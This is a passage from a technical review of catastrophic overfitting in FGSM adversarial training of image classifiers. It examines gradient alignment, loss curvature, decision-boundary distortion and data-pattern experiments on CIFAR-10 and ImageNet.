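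The ratio also improved when some of the training perturbations came from other networks with fixed weights. It rose from 7% to 13% or 18% for Inception v3, depending on the number of other networks, and from 8% to 14% for Inception ResNet v2. This supports the idea that training a network on its own single-step examples damages the approximation. The support is modest, because even at 18% the single step missed most of the available loss.

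### One network through the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked the gradients of their FGSM-trained ResNet-18 as it underwent catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For comparison, they trained one ResNet-18 on unaltered images and another on PGD-10 examples. Throughout training, they measured gradient alignment and the attack cosine on test images, along with accuracies and losses.

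The FGSM network had a gradient alignment of 0.85 before training, so FGSM was a reasonable attack from the first batch, which helps to explain why single-step training works at all. The alignment was 0.95 just before the collapse. It dropped to 0.05 around epoch 23, in the same epoch that accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and the attack cosine also fell sharply. The drop in alignment means that the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point of the ball grew from about 18 degrees to about 87. After the collapse, the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

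Until then, FGSM had reached at least 95% of the average loss that PGD found. On the scale that Tramèr and colleagues used, the ordinary Inception v3 reached only 19%. Single-step training had kept the loss close enough to linear for its own attack to work for more than twenty epochs, but the degradation that followed was much larger than any in the 2017 comparison.

The PGD-trained network also lost some alignment during training, but gradually, and it did not collapse. Some loss of alignment therefore seems to be normal in successful adversarial training. In the FGSM network, by contrast, alignment rose above its initial value and then almost entirely vanished in one epoch.

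Gradient alignment and the attack cosine should not count as independent evidence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report a very high correlation between them in all their experiments, including one on a network with only four filters. This is unsurprising, since both compare the gradient at the image with gradients elsewhere in the ball. The attack cosine does add a check on the signs of the gradient entries, which are what matter to the attack. When Pan repeated the experiment, the attack cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00. For perturbations at corners of the ball, this means that the share of pixel values the two attacks moved in opposite directions rose from about 9% to half.

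### A measure that uses no gradients

Gradient alignment is unreliable when the gradients are very small, so it helps that Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tracked their gradient-free linear approximation error. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at 8/255, with FGSM and with PGD-10. After each epoch, they recorded gradient misalignment (1 minus the alignment), the linear approximation error and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

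In FGSM training, the linear approximation error and gradient misalignment spiked together as accuracy under PGD dropped. In PGD-10 training, both measures stayed low throughout. The collapse therefore coincides with a real departure from linearity, not an artefact of comparing the directions of tiny gradients.

The attack's failure alone implies a large linear approximation error only at the worst point of the ball. Gradient alignment and the error measured by Abad Rocamora and colleagues are averages over random points, so they could have barely changed if the loss bent only near the FGSM corner or in a few rare directions. Both did change, so the nonlinearity had spread through the ball by the end of the epoch.

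The curves of Abad Rocamora and colleagues also show that, in the first 15 epochs, the linear approximation error of the FGSM network was already about ten times that of a network trained with their penalty on this error, yet the FGSM network had not collapsed. The attack can thus still work despite a tenfold difference in nonlinearity. The adaptive version of their method therefore treats an error as a warning when it is more than two standard deviations above the average of the earlier values. Using this relative threshold suggests that they did not find a fixed level that separates healthy networks from collapsing ones.

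Curvature can still explain this, because a very small error may grow tenfold and remain negligible compared with the gain that the gradient predicts. On this view, the attack works until nonlinearity passes some threshold. But the curves alone don't show where that threshold is, and without it one can't predict from the error at epoch 15 that a network will collapse at epoch 23.

### ImageNet

Most of these measurements come from small images. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the training on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, the results fit the CIFAR-10 pattern less well. The table gives the final accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

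| Radius | FGSM | Random-start FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Training did not collapse at radii of 2/255 and 4/255, even without a random start. This agrees with the theory in one respect, since the linear approximation should hold better at smaller radii. Gradient alignment still decreased gradually over the epochs, much as it did in the PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, which confirms that falling alignment is not in itself a sign of an approaching collapse.

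On ImageNet at 6/255, alignment and accuracy under PGD both dropped after about three epochs of random-start FGSM training, but not in plain FGSM training. The two quantities still moved together, so the link between misalignment and collapse holds here. It is harder to explain why random-start FGSM collapsed first. It takes a shorter step on average, so it should collapse later than plain FGSM, as it usually did on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The collapsed network also had a clean accuracy of 36.6%, against 51.5% for the FGSM network, although collapse on CIFAR-10 does not lower clean accuracy.

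Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge the contradiction but leave it unresolved, noting that repeating the runs with several random seeds would take too much computation. The result may come from a single unlucky run, or the ImageNet schedule, which changes image resolution in three stages, may affect the loss in ways that the smaller experiments do not capture. There isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

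Plain FGSM training can also suffer catastrophic overfitting on ImageNet. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the same architecture on slightly smaller images and report 42.6% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 but only 5.2% at 8/255, with a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. Training with their penalty gave 12.4% at 8/255. If the two set-ups are comparable, plain FGSM probably starts to fail between 6/255 and 8/255 on ImageNet.

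In the published NeurIPS reviews of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper, one reviewer pointed to these gaps, asking why there was no collapse on ImageNet and how alignment evolved there. After reading the reply, the reviewer still thought it unclear how far the analysis extends beyond low-resolution images. That seems a fair assessment of the published curves.

### Why a random point is only a stand-in

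Whether FGSM succeeds depends on the loss at one corner of the ball and on how that loss compares with the largest loss in the ball. Gradient alignment measures neither of these, and it compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point, not at the FGSM corner.

A random point in the ε-ball is closer to the image than a corner is. If each pixel change is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, its average square is ε²/3, so the point typically lies at 1/√3, or about 58%, of the distance to a corner. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is an L2 distance of about 1.0 instead of 1.74. If the loss were equally curved in both directions, the second-order error of a linear approximation would be a third as large at the random point as at the corner.

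Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the loss is less linear in the direction of the FGSM training attack than in random directions. They used 512 test images and two networks, one trained ordinarily and one with PGD. Starting from FGSM perturbations and random corners of the ball, they set varying fractions of the entries to zero to get perturbations of different lengths, then measured the linear approximation error of each. For both networks, the error was much higher for FGSM perturbations than for random ones of the same length.

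The input gradient depends on a forward and a backward pass through the network, and *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) interprets gradient alignment as a measure of how sensitive the two passes together are to random noise. An attack is not random noise, so a network could be insensitive to noise and still have a loss that bends sharply along the FGSM direction. Alignment would then be high even though the attack failed. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether random sampling becomes a problem for images with many pixels, and contrasted it with the method of Qin and colleagues, which searches for the worst violation of linearity in the ball.

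An attack can succeed even when the attack cosine is low. On the ordinary Inception v3, the cosine was 0.13, but the single step still fooled the network on 69.6% of the images.

In practice, gradient alignment at a random point has been a better substitute for alignment at the attacked point than these objections might suggest. The two are highly correlated, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that it made no substantial difference whether they penalised misalignment at a random point or at the FGSM point during training. Teymourian and colleagues prefer to compare the clean gradient with the gradient at the attacked point, partly because training computes both anyway. Random points are probably a reliable indicator of large changes, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.05, because a loss that is nonlinear even in mild directions is very likely to be nonlinear in the attack direction too.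 They are less informative about small changes, or about whether a network with an alignment of 0.8 is safe from catastrophic overfitting.

### What the timing of the curves leaves open

The epoch curves show that the gradient turned, the attack failed and robustness vanished in the same epoch, both in the CIFAR-10 runs and in the ImageNet run that collapsed. This is consistent with the curvature explanation. If alignment had stayed near 0.95 while accuracy under PGD fell to zero, the gradient would not have turned, and the collapse would have needed another explanation.

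These measurements do not establish whether the bending comes before the loss of robustness. The bending may disable the attack and so remove the protection. Alternatively, as Pan proposes, the weights may drift to a place where robustness is poor and the attack is weak, and most of the bending may follow. An earlier change, such as one in the features the network uses, may also cause both. Every curve would jump in the same epoch in all three cases.

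With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 training has about 390 weight updates. In Pan's run the drop in robustness took 75 updates, so one measurement per epoch records only the states before and after it. Pan found no statistic measured once per epoch that gave a consistent warning. Teymourian and colleagues observed that alignment started to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD diverged, and per-epoch curves would not show this order.

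The curves also don't show why the gradient changes direction. A third NeurIPS reviewer asked Andriushchenko and Flammarion what makes alignment low in FGSM training. They could trace the change to a single filter in their four-filter network, but they could not identify particular filters responsible for it in deep networks.

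## Curvature measured on ordinary and altered images

Gradient directions show indirectly that the loss becomes more curved during catastrophic overfitting. Second-order measurements estimate this curvature directly, and researchers have tracked them over whole training runs. One group also caused catastrophic overfitting in otherwise stable runs by altering the training images, which let it study why the curvature increases.

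### Strong training attacks flatten the loss

Before catastrophic overfitting was named, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature to learn what successful adversarial training does to a network. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images and trained it further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the image towards the nearest class boundary. Because the network was already trained, they could attribute changes in its loss to the adversarial examples rather than to other effects of training from scratch.

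They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) by finite differences at 100 random test images, sorted the eigenvalues for each image, and averaged the sorted lists across images. Only a few of the original network's eigenvalues were large, and the further training reduced these strongly on both datasets.

Single-step attacks improved as a result. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255.

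| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM was far weaker than 20-step PGD on the original network, but the two attacks differed by only about four points on the fine-tuned network. Although the fine-tuned network is harder to fool, attacks on it need fewer steps to reach nearly their full strength. Single-step training depends on this condition, which here resulted from training on a multi-step attack.

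They also gave a theoretical reason why low curvature should make a network more robust. Suppose that the loss is quadratic, that its gradient g points along the direction of sharpest upward bending, and that the loss must rise by c before the network makes a mistake. If the curvature in that direction is ν, a step of Euclidean length r raises the loss by ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c gives the length of the smallest damaging perturbation:

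$$r=\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the smallest damaging perturbation has length 1 when the loss is linear, 0.5 when the curvature ν is 4, and about 0.33 when ν is 12. If the gradient does not point in the direction of greatest curvature, these lengths are lower bounds.

This argument concerns upward bending of the loss, which helps an attack that follows the gradient. Curvature can explain the collapse only if the loss bends in a way that defeats such an attack. High curvature can therefore make a network vulnerable without preventing FGSM from finding adversarial examples, and the 2018 theorem supports only the link between curvature and vulnerability.

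They also measured how closely the gradient aligns with the direction of highest curvature. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average absolute cosine between the two rose from 0.43 before fine-tuning to 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Curvature along the gradient does not change the gradient's direction, so the curvature that remained after fine-tuning was mostly of a kind that does little harm to a gradient attack. This is only approximately true for FGSM, which follows the gradient's signs.

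Some of the fall in curvature may reflect a less steep loss, because scaling a loss down shrinks its gradient and its Hessian eigenvalues by the same factor. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared ordinary and robustly trained ImageNet models and found that the average sum of absolute gradient entries was around 100 times smaller in the robust ones. For one transformer, it was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. A lower eigenvalue therefore shows a straighter loss only if it has fallen by a larger factor than the gradient.

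### Curvature over the course of training

These comparisons used fully trained networks, and the robust ones had been trained on strong attacks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues instead tracked curvature during single-step adversarial training runs that collapse. Throughout training, they estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue at each of the same 100 training images and averaged the results.

Curvature was tracked on both plain CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 images with an added artificial pattern. It rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training, well before any collapse. It then levelled off under PGD training, but under FGSM training it kept rising and exploded as the network collapsed.

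| Training images | ε | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Rises, then explodes at the collapse | Rises, then levels off |
| CIFAR-10 with an added pattern | 6/255 | Rises, then explodes; ends about 100 times higher than under PGD | Rises, then levels off |
| CIFAR-10 with the pattern, after removing its overlap with the images | 6/255 | Stays low, no collapse | Stays low |

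The 100-fold increase in curvature that people often remember was measured on the altered images. On ordinary images, curvature also rises sharply when catastrophic overfitting occurs without being deliberately induced.

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, had already seen something similar on unaltered CIFAR-10. They measured the length of the difference between the gradients at the image and at the FGSM point, so their measure covers the whole attack step. In FGSM training of a ResNet-18, it surged when accuracy under PGD dropped, while in PGD training it stayed small. Since they measured along the attack direction and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the sharpest bend near the image, the agreement is stronger evidence than repeating either measurement would be.

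Both measures are imperfect indicators of whether FGSM works. The largest eigenvalue measures upward bending, whereas FGSM lowers the loss only where the loss bends downwards along the step, so the eigenvalue is best read as a sign that the gradient is changing quickly. It is also averaged over 100 images, so a few extreme images could dominate it, and it isn't divided by the size of the gradient. The finite-difference step was 0.1. If that is a Euclidean distance on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, it is less than a tenth of the length of an FGSM step at 6/255 (about 1.3). In that case, the explosion means that the gradient had become unstable even close to the image, not just at the corner where FGSM lands.

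Among networks that have not catastrophically overfitted, differences in curvature seem to matter little for robustness. Huang and colleagues trained six networks with PGD and reported the average curvature of each. The smallest network had the lowest curvature, 0.282, and also the lowest accuracy under PGD, 38.3%. A ResNet-50 had twice the curvature, 0.565, and an accuracy of 44.8%. The networks differ in capacity, which confounds the comparison, but these results don't support the idea that every increase in curvature reduces robustness.

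### Making a stable run collapse

A correlation between curvature and robustness cannot show why the loss becomes more curved. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) argued in *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*, the workshop version of the same study, that finding the cause requires intervening to induce catastrophic overfitting in a setting where it would not otherwise occur.

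They did this by changing the images. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 they chose a pattern the size of an image, built from low-frequency waves, which look like broad light and dark patches. They rounded every value in the pattern to +1 or −1, so that it shifts each pixel value by the same amount. Then they multiplied the pattern by a strength β and added it to every image of that class:

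$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Here v(y) is the pattern for the label y. The altered image contains the original image plus a simple signal that identifies its label. If β is large enough, a linear classifier can predict the label from the pattern alone.

How useful the pattern is for robust classification depends on how β compares with ε. An attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, and so can subtract up to ε of the pattern. If β is much smaller than ε, the attacker can erase the pattern and even replace it with another class's, so a robust network has to rely on the photograph. If β is much larger than ε, the pattern survives any attack. In between, a little of it survives. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, for example, the attacker can shrink the pattern to a strength of 2/255, which the photograph's own broad patches of light and dark can easily mask.

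They trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM for many combinations of β and ε, with three random seeds each, and tested the trained models with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Training radius | β much smaller than ε | β close to ε | β much larger than ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Robustness as on plain images | No collapse | High robustness from the pattern |
| 4/255 and 6/255 | Robustness as on plain images | Collapse to zero robust accuracy | High robustness from the pattern |
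| 8/255 | Collapse at most values of β, as on plain images | Collapse | Collapse at most values of β |

The middle row matters most. FGSM training on plain CIFAR-10 does not collapse at 4/255 or 6/255, but it does once the images carry a pattern slightly stronger than ε. Nothing else about the training changed, so the change in the data caused the collapse. The results were similar with other sets of patterns and with perturbations limited in Euclidean length.

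A small calculation from the workshop paper shows why the overlap between pattern and photograph matters. Take two classes, marked by adding βu to the photographs of one and −βu to those of the other, where u has Euclidean length 1. Suppose the photographs themselves have a component along u of at most γ in either direction. A classifier that uses only the component along u then gives a score of at least β − γ for one class and at most −(β − γ) for the other. A perturbation of length r can change the score by at most r, so this classifier is robust up to a radius of β − γ. Without overlap, γ is zero and the classifier is robust up to β. With overlap, the pattern alone is no longer enough at radii just below β, and the network has to use the photograph as well.

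### What the network was looking at

To find out which information each network used, they tested it on three sets of images: the altered test images, the original CIFAR-10 test images, and images carrying the pattern of a wrong class. In the last set, the photograph and the pattern point to different labels, so a prediction cannot match both. They trained all of these networks with β = 8/255 and used ε = 6/255 for adversarial training.

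Ordinary training produced a network that relied on the pattern alone. It classified images with the correct pattern almost perfectly, did little better than chance on the original photographs, and misclassified nearly every image with a wrong pattern. PGD training produced a network that used both the pattern and the content of the photographs. It did better than chance on all three sets, and better with the correct pattern than with none.

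The FGSM network behaved like the PGD network until it collapsed, around epoch 10 in the workshop paper and epoch 8 in the later version. After that it behaved like the ordinary network. Its accuracy dropped on the original photographs and on images with a wrong pattern but stayed high on the altered images, because it had stopped using the photograph.

The FGSM perturbations changed at the same time. Before the collapse they visibly resembled the patterns. Afterwards they looked like noise, although the network depended on the patterns even more. An effective attack would have targeted the patterns, so the gradient no longer pointed to the network's real weakness.

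### Removing the overlap

The decisive control kept the patterns but stopped them from interacting with the photographs. Before adding the pattern, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed each image's components along all ten patterns. This made γ zero in the calculation above, so the pattern became a clean signal, robust up to a radius that depended only on β.

FGSM training did not collapse for any tested combination of β and ε. The network used only the photograph when β was smaller than ε and only the pattern when β was larger, so it never needed to combine them. Curvature stayed low throughout both FGSM and PGD training at β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the values at which the unprojected images had produced the collapse and the hundredfold difference in curvature.

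This is strong evidence that the collapse on the altered images depended on the overlap. It is weaker evidence about curvature, because the projection also made the task much easier. With a clean pattern stronger than ε, a linear classifier is enough, and a network may have a nearly linear loss simply because the problem is easy. This is close to the claim by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues that networks increase the curvature of the loss when robustness requires them to combine features. But the control cannot separate the effect of combining features from the effect of difficulty in general.

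Oddly, the combinations without a collapse include ε = 8/255, a radius at which FGSM training on plain CIFAR-10 does collapse. When β is small, the projected images are close to ordinary photographs with at most ten of their 3,072 dimensions removed. If training on these is stable at 8/255, the projection affects the photographs themselves as well as their relation to the pattern. Perhaps those few low-frequency directions carry information involved in the natural collapse. This would fit the general idea that the data matter, but it means that the projection is not a perfectly clean control.

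### How well the proposed chain holds up

From these experiments, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues inferred a causal chain. A network first learns easy features that are not robust, then combines them with more complex features because training against the attack requires robustness. This combination makes the loss more curved, which makes FGSM ineffective. Training then no longer pushes the network to be robust, and the network goes back to the easy features.

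To further test the link between combining features and curvature, they froze the network at several points in training and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal representation, to see how much of the original CIFAR-10 information that representation contained. Under PGD training on the altered images, the classifier's accuracy rose much as curvature did. Under FGSM training it rose at the same rate until the collapse and then declined. On the projected images it stayed low, as did curvature. So curvature rose only where networks were learning to extract information from the photographs. This is only a correlation across a handful of runs, but it matches what the account predicts.

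They also proved that robustness can require more nonlinearity than accuracy. In their construction, each input contains a string of bits and a number that lies above or below a threshold depending on the label. When the number is far from the threshold, it gives the label safely. When it is close, an attacker can push it across, but then the parity of k particular bits (whether an even or odd number of them are 1) gives the label. A linear classifier can be perfectly accurate using the number alone, but it is not robust. A robust classifier must also compute the parity, which no polynomial of degree below k can do accurately. The proof does not show that photographs resemble such data. It also concerns the classifier's decision rule, which need not be nonlinear inside the perturbation ball around each input.

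Curvature rises early in both FGSM and PGD training, but PGD training remains robust, so moderate curvature is not enough to cause a collapse. Curvature can therefore explain the failure of FGSM only if something stops the rise under PGD and not under FGSM. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that multi-step attacks find the bends in the loss, so that training on these attacks flattens the loss again, while FGSM follows a linear approximation and cannot detect the bends. This is plausible, and the 2018 results on fine-tuning show that training on a multi-step attack does flatten the loss. But it makes the explosion in curvature partly a consequence of the weak attack, because FGSM fails to contain the curvature, which then weakens FGSM further.

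Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked curvature under two single-step methods that avoid catastrophic overfitting. GradAlign adds a penalty on gradient misalignment to the training loss. The other method adds stronger random noise to the image before the FGSM step and does not clip the result. Curvature did not explode under either method. This fits the causal chain, but curvature should also stay limited in any run that avoids catastrophic overfitting, whatever the reason, so the curves alone do not show which came first.

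*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found, in a much simpler network, that keeping the loss highly linear may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. If that holds for larger networks, the loss can be quite nonlinear without causing the collapse, as long as the nonlinearity is not the kind that makes the training attack fail.

The final step, the return to easy features, is the best supported on the altered images because the three test sets measure it directly. It is also the hardest step to check elsewhere. In ordinary CIFAR-10 nobody knows which features are easy, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues considered separating them difficult or even impossible.

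### From added patterns to natural images

The workshop paper is inconsistent about whether the natural collapse at 8/255 happens for the same reason. It says in one place that the collapse can be a consequence of interacting features, and in another that it is one. The experiments support only the weaker statement, since they show that one property of the data is enough to cause a collapse, not that every collapse has this cause. An added pattern is also unlike anything in a photograph, because it is perfectly predictive, identical in every image of a class and readable by a linear classifier. It triggers the collapse only when its strength falls within a fairly narrow range around ε.

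The best evidence that natural features matter is an experiment in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied a low-pass filter to CIFAR-10 and trained with FGSM at 8/255. The filter removes fine detail and keeps the broad shapes, without adding any pattern to the images. Robust accuracy rose from 0.0% on the unfiltered images to 47.0%. At 16/255, however, the filtered images still gave 0.0%. The account could explain this if the remaining features are no longer robust by themselves at the larger radius, so that the network must again combine them with others, but nobody has identified these features. The filter may also have helped simply by removing directions in which the network could bend its loss.

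Other measurements on unaltered images partly fit a return to less robust features. Pan measured a rise in clean accuracy, which one would expect if the network had gone back to useful but fragile features. But the training loss did not improve, so training does not seem to reward this shortcut. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports a loss of shared features, which resembles what happened to the photographs in the altered data, though here too the forgetting may have come after the collapse.

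*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports that collapsed networks respond to universal triggers that differ between classes. On this backdoor account, the easy signal is in the perturbations that the training attack adds, whereas Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues place it in the images themselves. Their observation that perturbations look like noise after the collapse does not rule out the backdoor account, because a network may still be able to infer the label from what looks like noise to a person. The two accounts might describe the same process at different stages, with features in the images starting the collapse and patterns in the perturbations sustaining it.

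Accuracy under PGD is not always a safe test of whether a network has collapsed. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a case in which PGD, like FGSM, failed to find damaging perturbations, while AutoAttack succeeded. This could extend the curvature explanation to PGD, because a sufficiently irregular loss might defeat an attack even if it recomputes the gradient at every step. But AutoAttack also uses a different loss function and an attack without gradients, so its success could equally reflect vanishing gradients in an overconfident network.

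## The shape of the loss along the attack direction

Gradient alignment and the Hessian results summarise how much the loss bends inside the perturbation ball, but not the shape of the bend, which determines whether it weakens the attack. Several groups have studied this shape by testing the network at points on the straight line between an image and its FGSM example. Single-step training never tests these points, because FGSM goes from the image to the end of the line in one step.

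### Robust at the full step, vulnerable before it

Kim and colleagues found that collapsed networks can classify an image correctly after the full FGSM step but misclassify it after a fraction of the step. They called this decision boundary distortion. The decision boundary is the surface where the network's prediction changes from one class to another. A longer step along the FGSM direction does more damage in a healthy network, but in a distorted one the line along that direction leaves the region of the correct class and re-enters it before reaching the corner of the ball, much as the loss in the one-pixel example rises and then falls.

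Their measure considers only images that the network classifies correctly both before the attack and after the full FGSM step δ. Distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassifies somewhere in between:

$$d=\frac{\#\{x:\ x\text{ and }x+\delta\text{ correct},\ x+k\delta\text{ wrong for some }0<k<1\}}{\#\{x:\ x\text{ and }x+\delta\text{ correct}\}}$$

To estimate it, they tested 100 points on each image's line.

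They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, using random-start FGSM with a step of 1.25ε, and examined the final collapse batch by batch. From batch 240 of epoch 71, accuracy under PGD-7 dropped rapidly on the training batches, while the distortion and the accuracy under FGSM rose. The average change that PGD-7 made to a pixel value shrank, which agrees with Wong and colleagues' observation that attacks on collapsed networks end further inside the ball. The squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value, which would make the gradient about six times as long, although the plot's caption refers to the length and not its square.

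In this run, distortion appeared when robustness first collapsed at epoch 22, disappeared while robustness temporarily returned, and came back with the final collapse. This is better evidence of a link between distortion and the loss of robustness than a single jump would be, because a quantity that simply grew during training would not have fallen when robustness returned. Distortion stayed at zero throughout training with two-step PGD and with TRADES, a multi-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Both methods reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on the training batches.

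Kim and colleagues also plotted the region around one training image as the collapse began. At first the network correctly classified every point up to the full FGSM step. After an update on the FGSM example, a narrow misclassified interval appeared between the image and that example, and it widened as training went on. They argued from this that the fixed length of the training perturbation, not its direction, causes the collapse.

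Distortion covers only points along the attack direction, so a network can have zero distortion and still be vulnerable elsewhere in the ball. It also excludes images that the network misclassifies after the full step, and it gives a narrow vulnerable interval the same weight as a wide one.

### Accuracy at different step lengths

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured accuracy at many points along the attack direction for a ResNet-18 that they trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. The model collapsed at around epoch 13. At epochs 12 and 13, accuracy fell as the step grew longer. At epochs 14 and 15, it was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose at longer steps. For the rest of training, the 20% step continued to reduce accuracy more than the 60% or full step.

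Teymourian and colleagues also used negative step sizes, which move the image down the gradient. Their collapsed network, trained at 8/255, had high FGSM accuracy at 6/255 and −2/255 but low accuracy at 2/255 and −6/255. The low accuracy at 2/255 occurs at a quarter of the training step, close to the 20% that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found. The low accuracy at −6/255 is more surprising, because moving down the gradient should make an image easier to classify. The loss must have risen again in that direction. The two points with low accuracy are 8/255 apart, the size of the training step, and so are the two with high accuracy. This may be a coincidence, since the pattern is based on four values from one network.

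They called the pattern epsilon overfitting because the network does well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others. They attributed it to training with a fixed and fairly large step, which lowers the loss only where the perturbations land. Near the image, accuracy changed smoothly with the step size, which they took as a sign that the loss curves in a regular way and isn't just jagged.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported an early hint of this problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). When they kept ε fixed during training, the network became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each training example.

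The loss becomes distorted earlier for some images than for others. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by the length of their input gradients, averaged over a 30-epoch run that did not collapse. They then trained a new network with a longer step, 14/255, to provoke a collapse. The loss became distorted first for the tenth of images with the largest gradients, and their average loss peaked in the middle of the allowed range. The loss curved much less for the tenth with the smallest gradients. Networks trained only on images with large gradients also collapsed at shorter steps than networks trained only on images with small ones.

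If the loss were equally curved for all images, the quadratic formula for overshooting would predict the opposite, because a larger gradient lets a longer step keep raising the loss. For the images with large gradients, the curvature must therefore have been larger by a greater factor than the gradient. Averages over a dataset can hide this, since the mean may look normal even when the loss is already strongly curved for a tenth of the images.

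### When the vulnerable interval appears

If the vulnerable interval on the FGSM line caused the collapse, it should be present when robustness starts to fall. To test this, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed their FGSM run from epoch 12 and took measurements at every batch for four epochs of 196 batches each.

| Batches after epoch 12 | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Steps along the FGSM line |
|---|---|---|
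| 0 to 140 | Robust | Longer steps do more damage |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Steps of every length become nearly harmless |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | The 20% step becomes more damaging than the full step |

In the middle stage the network was losing its robustness, yet no point on the FGSM line was a good attack. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary, needed more steps but found ever smaller perturbations that fooled the network. The nearest boundary was moving closer to the inputs, but not in the FGSM direction. The vulnerable interval appeared, and the gradient grew rapidly, only after accuracy under PGD-10 had reached zero.

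So in this run the distortion did not start the collapse. A shorter step in the same direction would not have helped during the middle stage, which counts against Kim and colleagues' claim that step length is the only problem. That stage looks more like the two-pixel example, where the direction itself is wrong.

The two sets of measurements do not fully agree. Kim and colleagues saw distortion rise as robustness fell, with no long delay. They used a random start and a step of 1.25ε, whereas Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used neither. A longer training step may well bend the loss along the line sooner. Each group also studied only one collapse in this detail. The safest conclusion is that a collapsed network usually ends up with a vulnerable interval on the FGSM line, but can lose its robustness before that interval appears.

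### Collapse under a one-step DeepFool attack

FGSM always takes a step of the same length. To test a variable length, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained the same network on examples from a single step of DeepFool. That step uses a linear approximation to estimate where the nearest decision boundary is and moves the image just past it, so each image gets its own step length.

Training still collapsed at ε = 8/255, though not at 6/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall at about epoch 36 and reached zero at about epoch 65, whereas with FGSM training the fall took little more than one epoch.

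| After the collapse | FGSM training | One-step DeepFool training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the training perturbation | Unchanged | Much shorter |
| Most damaging part of the line | About 20% of the step | The full step |
| New boundary along the line | Yes | No |
| Distance from the image to the nearest boundary | Much smaller | Smaller |
| Length of the input gradient | Rises sharply | Rises, but to almost ten times less |

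These shapes depend on the networks, not on the attacks used to probe them. The FGSM-trained network was more vulnerable to short steps than to long ones along both the FGSM and DeepFool directions, whereas the DeepFool-trained network did not show this pattern along either direction.

A collapse therefore does not require a vulnerable interval on the attack line, but it probably still requires nonlinearity. DeepFool divides the gap between two class scores by the size of the gradient of that gap, so a steeper gradient near the image gives a shorter step. Each step should have carried its image just across a boundary, but after the collapse the network classified most of the resulting images correctly, because the linear approximation had placed the boundary too close. The training attack failed because the linear approximation was poor, as the curvature explanation says, but its steps were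 too short, whereas those of FGSM were too long.

### Multi-step perturbations become shorter

Another way to detect bending is to look at the length of the perturbations that multi-step attacks return. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, used the Frank-Wolfe attack for this. At each step, it finds the corner of the ball that FGSM would choose from the current point and moves part of the way towards it:

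$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t)\,\delta_t+\gamma_t\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta_t,y;\theta)\big)$$

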